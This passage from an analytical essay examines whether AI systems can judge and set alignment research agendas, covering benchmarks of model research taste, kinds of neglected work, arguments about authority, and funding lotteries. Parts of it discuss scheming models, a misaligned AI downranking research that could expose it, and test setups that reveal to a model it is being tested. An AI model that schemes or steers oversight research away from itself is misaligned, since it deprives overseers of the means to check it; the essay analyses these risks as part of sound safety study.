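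The definition of tractability partly explains this. Raters had to say whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this definition disadvantages slow research, and it presumably also disadvantages research whose progress is hard to measure. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding information that is represented inside a model but missing from its output.

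The ranking also rests on few ratings per area, fewer than three on average, because each respondent rated only about five areas. The top area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance, all of them 5. If one had been a 4, the area would have fallen to third. The survey also mainly invited researchers whose papers it cited as examples of each area, so an approach with no papers had no researchers to represent it.

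Research directions also gain and lose support for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended one of the field's newest large funds. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had spent about a decade on mathematical theories of idealized agents, moved from research to communications and policy. Nobody had solved the problems they were working on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback faded from debates about safety because companies adopted it as standard practice. Funding doesn't reliably follow attention either. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, multiplied for years while dedicated grants stayed small. A system that learned its priorities from counts of papers and grants could mistake any of these patterns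 for evidence of how good the ideas are.

### Can AI systems judge safety proposals?

An AI system could improve on this record if it had good research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced the first benchmark of how well models judge AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 was given 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for a fellowship programme, and it inferred the questions that might have motivated them. The team discarded the poor questions and added some of its own, for a total of 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question.

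Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To test whether the preferences were reliable, Baig and colleagues checked how often each one matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
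|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

On an ordinary pair of proposals, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion helped only where someone ended up confident, and the 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons. Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal.

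The benchmark keeps only the clearer cases, in which a confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart. It has 92 pairs, many of which compare proposals for different questions, and other researchers' scores agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was statistically distinguishable from guessing.

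Even the 60% figure is uncertain. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring above the range expected from luck would still have been more than one in three. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, so the 92 pairs provide less information than 92 independent pairs would.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 does have some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and Baig and colleagues report that it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Those figures imply that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Models probably gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs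 by 17 percentage points. A funder using a model with this bias could reward applicants for echoing the wording of its call.

The comparison with people is also less one-sided than the scores of 60% and 77% make it look. Only the people had discussed the proposals, and in an online thread about *TASTE* a co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. A commenter there calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The published scores also stop at August 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

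### What agreement with experts leaves out

A high score on TASTE would show that a model can predict which proposals a small group of researchers prefer. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the score would not show that the preferred ones lead to better research. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

The range of proposals matters even more for agenda-setting. The original 93 proposals all described empirical projects for one or two people over four months. They covered AI control (keeping a system safe even if it tries to cause harm), model organisms (models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them) and scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). A model could therefore get a perfect score without comparing an experiment with a theoretical project, comparing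 a four-month study with a ten-year one, or judging whether a fifth study of the same problem was worth funding.

Models do much better when they judge arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments and proofs can't settle. The largest test contains 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model rates each argument, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and human experts' ratings, multiplied by 100 (Epoch AI). On the combined index, where 0 is random guessing and the realistic ceiling is about 91, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6. The best scores have risen fairly steadily since late 2024.

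Opus 5 leads this index but scored near chance on TASTE. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model can do well by learning her standards from the detailed rubric. TASTE instead uses the preferences of several people who often disagree. It also requires a model to predict how research that nobody has done will turn out, while an argument can be judged mostly from what is on the page.

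### Problems without a benchmark

If AI systems set the alignment agenda, five kinds of work would be most at risk of neglect. For each, researchers have observed at most part of this neglect.

| Work at risk | Observed so far | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Problems without a benchmark | Agents do best where they can check progress cheaply | They would choose such problems over others |
| Fuzzy conceptual work | Models judge safety proposals poorly, but conceptual arguments fairly well | They would give this work too few resources |
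| Failures that appear only over long runs | A short time limit steered agents away from slow methods | They would also avoid slow questions |
| Questions that are unsafe to test by trial | Nothing about what agents choose | The whole effect |
| Approaches thin in the literature | Agents' methods and ideas stay close to published ones | They would neglect whole directions |

A problem is outcome-gradable if a computer can score progress on it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists several examples: weak-to-strong generalization, scored by the performance gap recovered; the alignment of released models, scored by automated audits; and AI control, scored by automated attacks. Cooper and colleagues quote the evaluation group METR, which found agents "exceptionally strong" on problems where verifying progress and trying many approaches take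 few resources.

Developers train models on tasks with reliable feedback, so models get better at those tasks, and any system that allocates resources by past progress will then favour those tasks further. Suppose an AI system divides computing time among ten research directions each month according to how much each one improved. If three of them have no measure of progress, the system will record no improvement for them and their share will shrink to nothing, even if one of them produced the most important idea of the year.

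The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from outside alignment research. Fujimura's agent discarded questions it could not check against public data, but its instructions required this, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do without that rule.

Leike suggests that people could make more areas gradable by writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimize for it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. That would shrink this blind spot, but someone would still have to notice what the guide leaves out. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents to eventually write the measures themselves. A flaw in one of those measures would then affect every study that relied on it.

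### Conceptual work and fuzzy tasks

Some questions may never have a good scoring guide. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. He calls the easiest kind to evaluate "number-go-up", where the main question is whether a measure improved. In "normal science", people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", people can't rely on experiments or proofs, so they have to evaluate the work by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy.

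Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging such work. Their record is much weaker on conceptual questions, which experiments often depend on. For example, researchers have no agreed definition of scheming, which is roughly when a model secretly pursues its own goals. An agent can raise a model's score on a test for scheming without anyone knowing whether the test measures the behaviour they are worried about.

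Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, make a similar argument about what they call "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, which have no clear scoring rule and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They include steering a body of research among these tasks, which involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. If they are right, setting a research agenda is among the tasks that developers least know how to train AI systems to do.

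Their main concern is the final safety assessment, in which someone combines many studies into an estimate of how likely a new model is to be scheming. Even if every study is correct, the estimate can be badly wrong if the studies share an assumption. Suppose the chance of scheming is one in five before any research. Ten studies then find no sign of it, and each had a 50% chance of missing it if the model was scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and so succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one study, and the chance is still 11%.

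The same mistake would distort the agenda. An AI system that treated the ten studies as independent would estimate that almost no risk remained and assign little value to checking the theory. It would spend the money elsewhere, or on an eleventh study of the same type.

People make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium. They expect AI errors to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same errors, whereas separate groups of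 people have some chance of making different ones.

This argument is about future systems, and evidence from current ones gives it only indirect support. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite devoting much of its work on scalable oversight to them. The results on conceptual arguments give some reason to doubt the argument, because a system that can tell a good philosophical objection from a bad one might well see the value of conceptual work, even if it isn't yet good at choosing between experiments.

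### Slow failures and dangerous tests

Some failures take a long time to appear. An agent might behave well for an hour but drift over months of work. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next is safe, so a small flaw could grow over several generations without showing up clearly in any single experiment.

An agent with a fixed budget has a strong reason to avoid such questions. The chip time for one six-week experiment is enough for about 2,000 half-hour ones. If the agent's reward depends on the best result it finds, 2,000 attempts will nearly always look better than one. In Anthropic's August experiment, the half-hour limit on training runs discouraged agents from using reinforcement learning. People had set that limit, so this is evidence that deadlines shape an agent's methods, not that the agent is impatient. Human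 funders set deadlines too, but a grant of four months or two years leaves room for far slower work.

Other questions are dangerous to answer by experiment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for UK AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can start it on a simulated trading account, move it to a real one, and later let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher but usually bearable risk. Testing directly whether a superintelligent system is aligned would require deploying it, and if it were misaligned, the result might come too late to use.

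Researchers therefore have to study substitutes, such as weaker models. Agents can do that work quickly, so an AI-led agenda could produce many precise results about small models but give little attention to whether those results apply to stronger ones. The note doesn't discuss how agents choose topics, so this prediction is an inference.

How serious the problem is depends on how much we can learn about later models from today's. The note identifies this as a central disagreement, along with how gradually capabilities will improve. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what researchers learned about the old one should still apply, and testing the new one would be only slightly more dangerous. If capabilities jump, the older models used as substitutes could mislead everyone at once. A similar difficulty already exists on a smaller scale. Laws against producing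 child sexual abuse material prevent researchers from directly testing whether a model would generate it, so they have to look for indirect methods.

### Approaches with few papers

Language models learn what research looks like mainly from text, and text about an approach is scarce until people have worked on it. In TASTE, the model that wrote the proposals received summaries of existing papers. Anthropic's August agents and those that Tang and Yang studied tended to stay close to the literature they started from.

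A small test from August 2026 suggests some limits to models' research ideas. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* took four recent safety papers, hid every experiment except the main one, and asked seven models to propose what should come next, with up to 64 proposals each. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the seven, judged whether any proposals matched the hidden experiments.

| Paper | Hidden findings | Recovered by at least one model |
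|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 11 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2 |

The last paper was hard because five of its seven hidden findings connected its main result to inoculation prompting, a recent technique in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread to other situations. Showing the models one of those findings did not make them much more likely to recover the rest. More capable models didn't clearly do better. With 64 proposals each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered at least as many findings as Fable 5 on all four papers.

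The test covers only four papers, and the scoring treats the human researchers' path as the right one, so a model that proposed better experiments would have received no credit for them. The results do show that seven models from two companies can all miss the same connection, so consulting several models may not give alignment researchers the variety they might hope for.

None of this shows that an AI system would neglect a whole direction of research. Models are trained on a much wider range of writing than any person has read, and a system asked to look for abandoned ideas might find many. The risk is greater if nobody asks and the system bases its priorities on what the literature discusses most, because each round of AI-written papers would then make the popular approaches look more established.

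### Would automation free people for the rest?

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from running experiments to designing good evaluations. If agents take over the gradable work, people will have more time for everything else, so the field's overall agenda could become broader even if the AI agenda is narrow.

Leike makes the optimistic case in more detail. Over six months in 2025, successive Claude models did much better on automated audits similar to the one in Anthropic's August experiment. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and concludes that fairly simple changes in training can make models much better behaved. Meanwhile, Claude had gone from writing little of the team's research code to almost all of it. In an informal poll, managers in alignment research said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike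 adds that decisions based on taste take up a very small part of researchers' time, so automating the engineering would help enormously even if people kept making those decisions.

Time spent is a poor measure of importance in research, since a team can spend an hour choosing a direction and a year following it. Research judgment may also be hard to separate from engineering. A commenter on Leike's essay points out that an agent writing code makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't check them all.

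The people whom automation frees also might not move to the neglected questions. The managers in the poll were willing to trade staff for tools, which is different from moving staff to conceptual work. Biomedical scientists rarely go far from their previous topics, even for a lot of money, and an engineer who has spent years on training methods may not want to become a philosopher, or may not be good at it. Some of the freed time will go into checking the agents' output. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers may have to work through large volumes of AI research quickly, which makes them more likely to miss mistakes.

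### Could progress on gradable work unlock the rest?

Carlsmith instead argues that automated empirical research could help people automate conceptual research. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate AI work. They might test whether an oversight method helps non-experts judge an expert's answer, study how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones, or look for better ways to detect scheming. People would then use the best methods to supervise AI systems on questions that can't be tested by experiment.

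Leike similarly argues that people only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they can trust, which can then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. If its research taste is poor, they could train it on examples of good judgment, or let it try many ideas and have it replicate the most interesting results.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such experiments, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests all miss one kind of dishonesty, the agent can learn to predict their results very well and still design experiments that miss it too. Oversight methods that break a hard question into easier ones have a related weakness, because some of the easier questions still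 need judgment and nobody has a good way to combine answers that share the same uncertainties.

They do suggest ways to study the problem, some of which would suit automated researchers. One is to use questions that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and see which methods help the non-expert reach the right answer. Another is to give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training ended. These tests have known answers, so large numbers of agents could work on them. This supports part of Carlsmith's plan, though methods that succeed on these tests might still fail where no expert knows the answer.

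The early evidence on whether models' skill carries over from one kind of task to another is mixed. Models are getting steadily better at judging conceptual arguments, although developers can't train them on such questions as easily as on mathematics or code. But Opus 5's results show that a model can judge such arguments well and still be unable to predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

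Timing could matter as much as feasibility. Carlsmith warns that even if automated researchers can do the work, people may not have enough time for it or may not invest enough in it. If an AI-led agenda postponed the conceptual questions until better tools arrived, a developer might have to decide whether to release a much more capable model while those questions were still unanswered.

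## Who should hold authority over the agenda

Whether AI would choose research questions well is separate from whether it should have the authority to choose them, just as even the best surgeon needs the patient's consent. Heidari and Mohseni separate these questions by assuming AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, then asking what people should still decide. Six arguments bear on the answer.

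| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Funders should use the method that finds the best research for the money. AI does this better than panels. | AI should choose |
| Blind spots | Some good questions attract nobody because careers don't reward them. AI has no career. | AI should choose at least some questions |
| Values | Choosing a question means deciding whose needs matter most. Only people can legitimately decide that. | People should choose |
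| Accountability | Someone must answer for the choice. AI systems can't. | People should choose |
| Concentration | Science needs many independent choosers. A few AI systems and their owners would replace them. | AI should not choose for many fields at once |
| Self-judgment | Nobody should rank the research meant to check them. AI systems that rank alignment research do this. | AI should not choose alignment research |

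### When refusing AI would cost more

In some respects, human panels are not hard to improve on. In the UKRI data, two reviewers' scores for the same application correlated at only 0.24, and critics such as Kratsios think panels avoid unusual ideas. An AI system can read every application, and far more of the literature than any panel, at little cost, so it may be worth using even if it is somewhat less accurate than a panel.

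Suppose a funder supports the top fifth of its applications. If merit and scores follow a normal distribution, the winners' merit is on average about $1.4\,r$ standard deviations above the mean, where $r$ is the correlation between scores and merit. Refusing to let AI replace the panel is the costlier error when

$$r_{\mathrm{AI}}>r_{\mathrm{panel}}-\frac{c}{1.4\,v}$$

Here $c$ is the reviewing cost that AI would save per award, and $v$ is the value of one standard deviation of merit in a funded project.

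If reviewers make independent errors, the average of three reviewers' scores has a correlation with merit of about 0.70. If AI saved £14,000 per award and a standard deviation of merit were worth £100,000, an AI system would need a correlation of 0.60 to be good enough to replace the panel. If a standard deviation were worth £1 million, the system would need 0.69. Good research is often worth far more than the cost of reviewing it, so the higher threshold is probably more realistic. On the same assumptions, the best model in the UKRI study reached about 0.38.

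An AI system can be useful as an adviser at a much lower level of accuracy than it would need to make the decisions. Adding that model's scores to those of three reviewers, with suitable weights, would raise the correlation from 0.70 to about 0.73, provided its errors were independent of theirs. A fourth reviewer would raise it to about 0.75. A funder could therefore have good reason to consider an AI system's advice without letting it decide.

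These figures cover applications within one funding call, where everyone uses the same criteria. They don't measure how well AI would choose between fields. Most models judge AI safety proposals no better than chance.

### Questions that careers don't reward

Researchers may never ask a good question because nobody works in both fields it connects. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports a related argument that scientific communities may systematically overlook some research directions because they lack the concepts or combinations of methods to recognize them.

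*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) presents a system for finding such gaps. It links each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions, then takes random walks through these links. A walk might go from a property to a paper that mentions it, to one of that paper's authors, to another paper by that author, and then to a material in it. If many walks connect a material to a property, some scientist is probably well placed to make that connection.

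Using only research published before 2001, the system listed the 50 materials most likely to have a given property, such as converting heat into electricity. On average, about twice as many of its predictions later appeared in the literature as predictions from a method that used only the text of papers. In a test on COVID-19, up to 38% of the treatments it suggested entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only method.

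A drug enters a trial when experts consider it promising, so these results show that the system can predict what scientists will try, not that the treatments worked.

Sourati and Evans also reversed the system to look for pairs that seem scientifically related but that few scientists are in a position to connect, which they call "alien" hypotheses. The information scientist Don Swanson had found one by hand decades earlier. One group of papers linked thick blood to Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, and another showed that fish oil thins blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported the idea.

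Sourati and Evans report that their "alien" hypotheses, selected because nobody is likely to publish them, outperform published discoveries. An earlier version of their paper, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), describes "undiminished signs of scientific and technological promise". Signs of promise are weaker evidence than successful forecasts, but researchers can't use later publications to check whether hypotheses selected this way were right.

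This work supports letting AI find questions more than it supports letting AI choose them. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes such hypotheses as unfamiliar but understandable to scientists, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can evaluate them once someone has stated them. But the people evaluating them have the same career incentives as before. If nobody gets promoted for connecting two remote fields, a researcher with a veto has good reason to reject projects that do so. Someone would still have to give scientists a reason to spend time on an AI suggestion like the fish oil experiment.

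Users can also tune the same system to favor popular research topics or avoid them. Whoever controls that setting has a lot of influence over the agenda, even if the system generates every hypothesis.

### Values and well-ordered science

Suppose a health funder can afford one of two projects. The first has a 20% chance of producing a drug that gives 2,000 people ten more years of life. The second has a 60% chance of producing a treatment that halves the chronic pain of 100,000 people. The first project's expected benefit is 4,000 years of life, and the second's is halved pain for 60,000 people, so the choice depends on whether halving one person's pain is worth more than about 24 days of life. An AI system might estimate both probabilities better than any panel, but those estimates wouldn't determine how many days of life the pain relief is worth.

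In the 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard for research agendas called "well-ordered science". Kitcher imagines representatives of different points of view who learn what research could achieve and what other people need, and then agree on an agenda. Science is well ordered if its actual agenda matches the one they would agree on, whether or not such a discussion ever takes place.

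An AI system could in principle meet this standard by predicting the result of the imagined discussion. Heidari and Mohseni draw on Kitcher to make a stronger claim, that the process matters as well as the result. They compare it to an election, where even a certain prediction of the winner by AI would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

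The comparison is a persuasive argument against replacing public deliberation with AI, but most funders don't hold public deliberations. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected. A panel of twelve professors has no more electoral mandate than an AI system, and a system that surveyed patients carefully might represent them better. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this is a reason to make deliberation more inclusive. That seems right, but until deliberation is more inclusive, the argument from values is a weak defense of existing panels.

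Real discussions would also help check an AI system's prediction of what Kitcher's imagined representatives would decide. Nobody can observe that decision, but asking a few hundred people to learn about the options and debate them would provide an imperfect check.

Heidari and Mohseni would delegate many routine choices, as long as people set the standards and can reject the results. This is reasonable for choosing among 20 materials for a battery electrode. It is less clear what to delegate when thousands of routine choices add up to an agenda. If a system always selects the material that is cheapest to test, researchers could abandon the expensive ones without deciding to.

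They would have people choose the research questions even in an emergency. When a faster result would save many lives, they would let AI carry out and interpret research that nobody yet understands, if a democratic process approves this and the researchers disclose it. In a pandemic, having people choose the question would probably cause little delay, because everyone knows which disease to work on. Choosing among thousands of possible drugs is slower, but AI could do that as a routine choice.

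### Someone to answer for the choice

AI systems don't answer to professional norms or stake a reputation on their claims, and the scientific community can't penalize them as it does its members. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want accountable people to direct research, though they accept that AI systems might one day gain the standing to share that role.

Human reviewers aren't held accountable for much either. Many are anonymous, and a reviewer who rejects a project that later succeeds elsewhere rarely faces consequences. In practice the funder answers for the decision, and it could do the same for an AI system's decisions, as CRANE did when it agreed to reassess its applications.

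So the argument from accountability rules out decisions that nobody in charge can explain or reverse, but not all decisions by AI. CRANE could reverse its decision because it still had the applications. A funder that drops a whole field on an AI system's advice would find that harder to reverse ten years later, when the researchers have left and nobody has trained their successors. The case for a human decision is therefore stronger for closing a field than for rejecting a pilot project.

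### A few systems and their owners

Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that science produces surprises because thousands of researchers pursue questions that no committee has endorsed. If most research came to depend on a few large AI platforms, questions outside the platforms' priorities would become slower to study and harder to fund, even if no one forbade them. Jeannot's main example is the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

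Official documents support much of this account. The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and the president's science adviser another 30 days to review the list and coordinate its expansion. Participating agencies must use a shared computing platform for research aligned with the challenges. The Secretary updates the list every year, partly to match the administration's priorities. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), all 17 of its national laboratories take part.

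Jeannot seems to overstate the size of the Genesis Mission, at "tens of billions of dollars". The White House reports federal commitments of more than $5 billion (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026), and the Department of Energy reports $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners (*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

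Jeannot also writes that Genesis deliberately leaves out climate science. No challenge title mentions climate in the Department of Energy's original list of 26, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, or in its later list of 33, *Genesis Mission*. But both lists include a challenge on predicting US water supplies, which covers cloud physics and the water cycle and draws on a model of the Earth system. Its predictions extend weeks to years ahead, whereas climate projections usually cover decades. The lists give no reason for omitting climate, so they don't show whether the omission was deliberate. The later list, which more than 15 agencies developed, adds subjects such as chronic disease, childhood cancer and data from space missions.

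The programme has attracted researchers. One $293 million funding call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to the Department of Energy. If unsuccessful applicants also move towards a call's topic, as Mancuso and Broström found in Sweden, the call may have redirected many more people than it funded. It is less clear what other research has lost. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

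However, officials chose these challenges. The order assigns AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research, so Genesis is evidence of how a government can use an AI platform to steer science, not of what AI would choose. Governments can also concentrate power over research without AI. Song reports in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026) that the proposed rule that would give political appointees control over research grants drew nearly 500,000 public comments.

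AI could still make concentration harder to see. A minister who drops a topic has to change a budget or a call for proposals, and people can object, but a company that retrains a model might lower a topic's scores at 50 funders without intending to or finding out. Jeannot says AI is free from the confirmation biases that make whole communities miss promising directions, but also warns that agents built on the same models share systematic blind spots. The warning fits the evidence on current agents better, since their ideas tend to stay close to the existing literature. Heidari and Mohseni recommend publicly governed or open models for science, so that the scientific community can hold someone to account for how design choices favour some questions over others.

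### Ranking research on systems like itself

A misaligned AI system might give low rankings to the research most likely to expose it. To do this deliberately, it would need its own goals and the ability to identify which projects threatened them. But the ranking could go wrong without any such motive. A model that shares a weakness with the systems under study could underrate research on that weakness, and models may also favour proposals that resemble their own writing.

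A funder needs to know that an AI system is reliable before trusting its ranking of alignment research, but needs alignment research to find out whether the system is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni argue that confirming whether AI pursues human ends requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked. A second AI system trained in much the same way would provide only part of such a check.

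A modest bias would be hard to detect because experienced safety researchers often disagree about proposals, so a biased choice between two similar proposals would look like a reasonable difference of opinion. Suppose a fair judge would reject research on detecting deception in half of all close decisions, and an AI system would reject it in 60%. After 20 close decisions, we would expect the system to have rejected it 12 times, but a fair judge would have about a 25% chance of rejecting it at least that often. After 100, a fair judge would have only about a 3% chance of reaching at least 60 rejections. A funder that holds one call a year might need many years of records to notice the bias.

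People who choose alignment projects can have conflicts of interest too. AI companies employ many of the researchers and help pay for some public programmes, including UK AISI's. But a funder can exclude a company's employees from a decision and find reviewers with no stake in the result. It is much harder to find a capable AI system that has little in common with the systems under study. This makes the case for human authority stronger in alignment than in, say, materials science, even if AI becomes equally accurate in both. AI could still suggest projects and criticize people's choices.

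### A named researcher for each question

In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni proposed a rule that would let AI suggest research questions while people remain responsible for them. Public institutions and affected communities would set priorities. Within those priorities, a named researcher would be accountable for each question pursued, endorse it for reasons they can state, and have real authority to reject AI proposals.

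They chose this rule because colleagues can check whether a person can defend a question without AI, for example in a job talk or before a grant panel. If AI had ranked the question first, nobody can observe whether the person really "chose" it.

People can defend a choice they didn't really make. An AI system that ranks a question first can also supply good reasons for the ranking, which a competent researcher could learn in an afternoon. Heidari and Mohseni cite a mammogram-reading experiment as evidence that people anchor on an AI suggestion. They advise researchers to interpret their results before consulting AI, but offer this only as good practice because outsiders can't check whether researchers follow it.

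Approving the top-ranked question is also safer for the researcher. If the project fails, the researcher can point to the ranking, whereas someone who rejected the AI's first choice and then failed would have to explain that decision. Heidari and Mohseni want people to override AI openly so that others can contest the decision, which is sensible but could make researchers even more reluctant to override it. Researchers can also reject only the questions they see. If the system considers 1,000 questions and shows ten, the researcher can refuse all ten without learning about the other 990.

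The rule also doesn't define what counts as one question. In Anthropic's August experiment, people chose ten alignment failures and agents tried 1,601 methods for fixing them. If the failures are the questions, people were already answerable for them and the rule would change very little. If each method counts, a person spending even ten minutes on each would need about 267 hours, more than six working weeks. A thousand researchers could also comply with the rule while each endorsing, for good reasons, a similar question from the same system. Heidari and Mohseni think funders should address that problem by managing their portfolios to keep a wide range of questions open.

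A laboratory could measure how far its researchers' approval of an AI system's choices has become a formality. It could give them sets of ten candidate questions, showing the system's ranking for a randomly chosen half of the sets and hiding it for the rest. If researchers picked the top-ranked question 80% of the time with the ranking and 30% without it, seeing the ranking would have raised their agreement with the system by 50 percentage points. If they picked it 80% of the time either way, they would be agreeing with the system on their own judgement. The test would not show whether the top-ranked question was a good one.

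## Ways to protect exploration

Even a person with the final say over an agenda can choose only among the questions that reach them. Funders and AI researchers have tried or proposed several ways to keep other questions under consideration. These safeguards act at different stages, so each can recover only some of the questions that a ranking excludes.

### Drawing lots among fundable proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and a random draw picks the winners from those. This limits the damage from a preference that reviewers share. If a funder can afford 20 grants, a proposal that every panel would rank 30th never gets funded by rank, but in a draw it has the same chance as the other fundable proposals.

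The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the lottery picks the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

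The draw probably attracted many of the new applicants. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and found about 500 additional applicants a year. Fellows therefore have more applications to assess, and if the number of awards stayed the same, each applicant's chance of winning fell by about 40%. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* now makes unsuccessful applicants wait at least one round before resubmitting a proposal, even if it passed the threshold and lost only in the draw.

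The Academy does not yet know how the research turned out, and has extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German private funder, gave grants of up to €120,000 to risky projects in science and engineering through its "Experiment!" programme. From 2017, the programme selected projects in a way that allowed a comparison between those chosen by jury and those chosen by lottery. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes how a jury assessed 80 to 120 shortlisted applications per round and picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every fundable application, including the jury's picks, into a lottery drum and drew the same number again.

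About 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and the groups had similar numbers of patent applications. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), by DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, adds that the foundation funded more early-career researchers and more subjects that rarely win grants. The increase in rarely funded subjects is the closest any of these trials comes to measuring variety of ideas.

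The comparison is too small to show that the jury's judgment added nothing. If each group had 60 projects, the result would be compatible with a true difference of about 17 percentage points in either direction. Publication is also a low bar for a programme meant to produce a few exceptional successes. If 4% of the jury's picks and 2% of the others led to a breakthrough, a trial of this size would almost certainly miss the difference.

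The amount of merit lost in a random draw depends on how many proposals enter it. Suppose a funder supports a fifth of its applications, and the average score from three reviewers has a correlation of 0.70 with merit. The UKRI data would give that correlation if reviewers' errors were independent.

| Who enters the draw | Average merit of the winners, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
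| Nobody (the top 20% win) | 0.98 |
| The top 30% | 0.81 |
| The top 60% | 0.45 |

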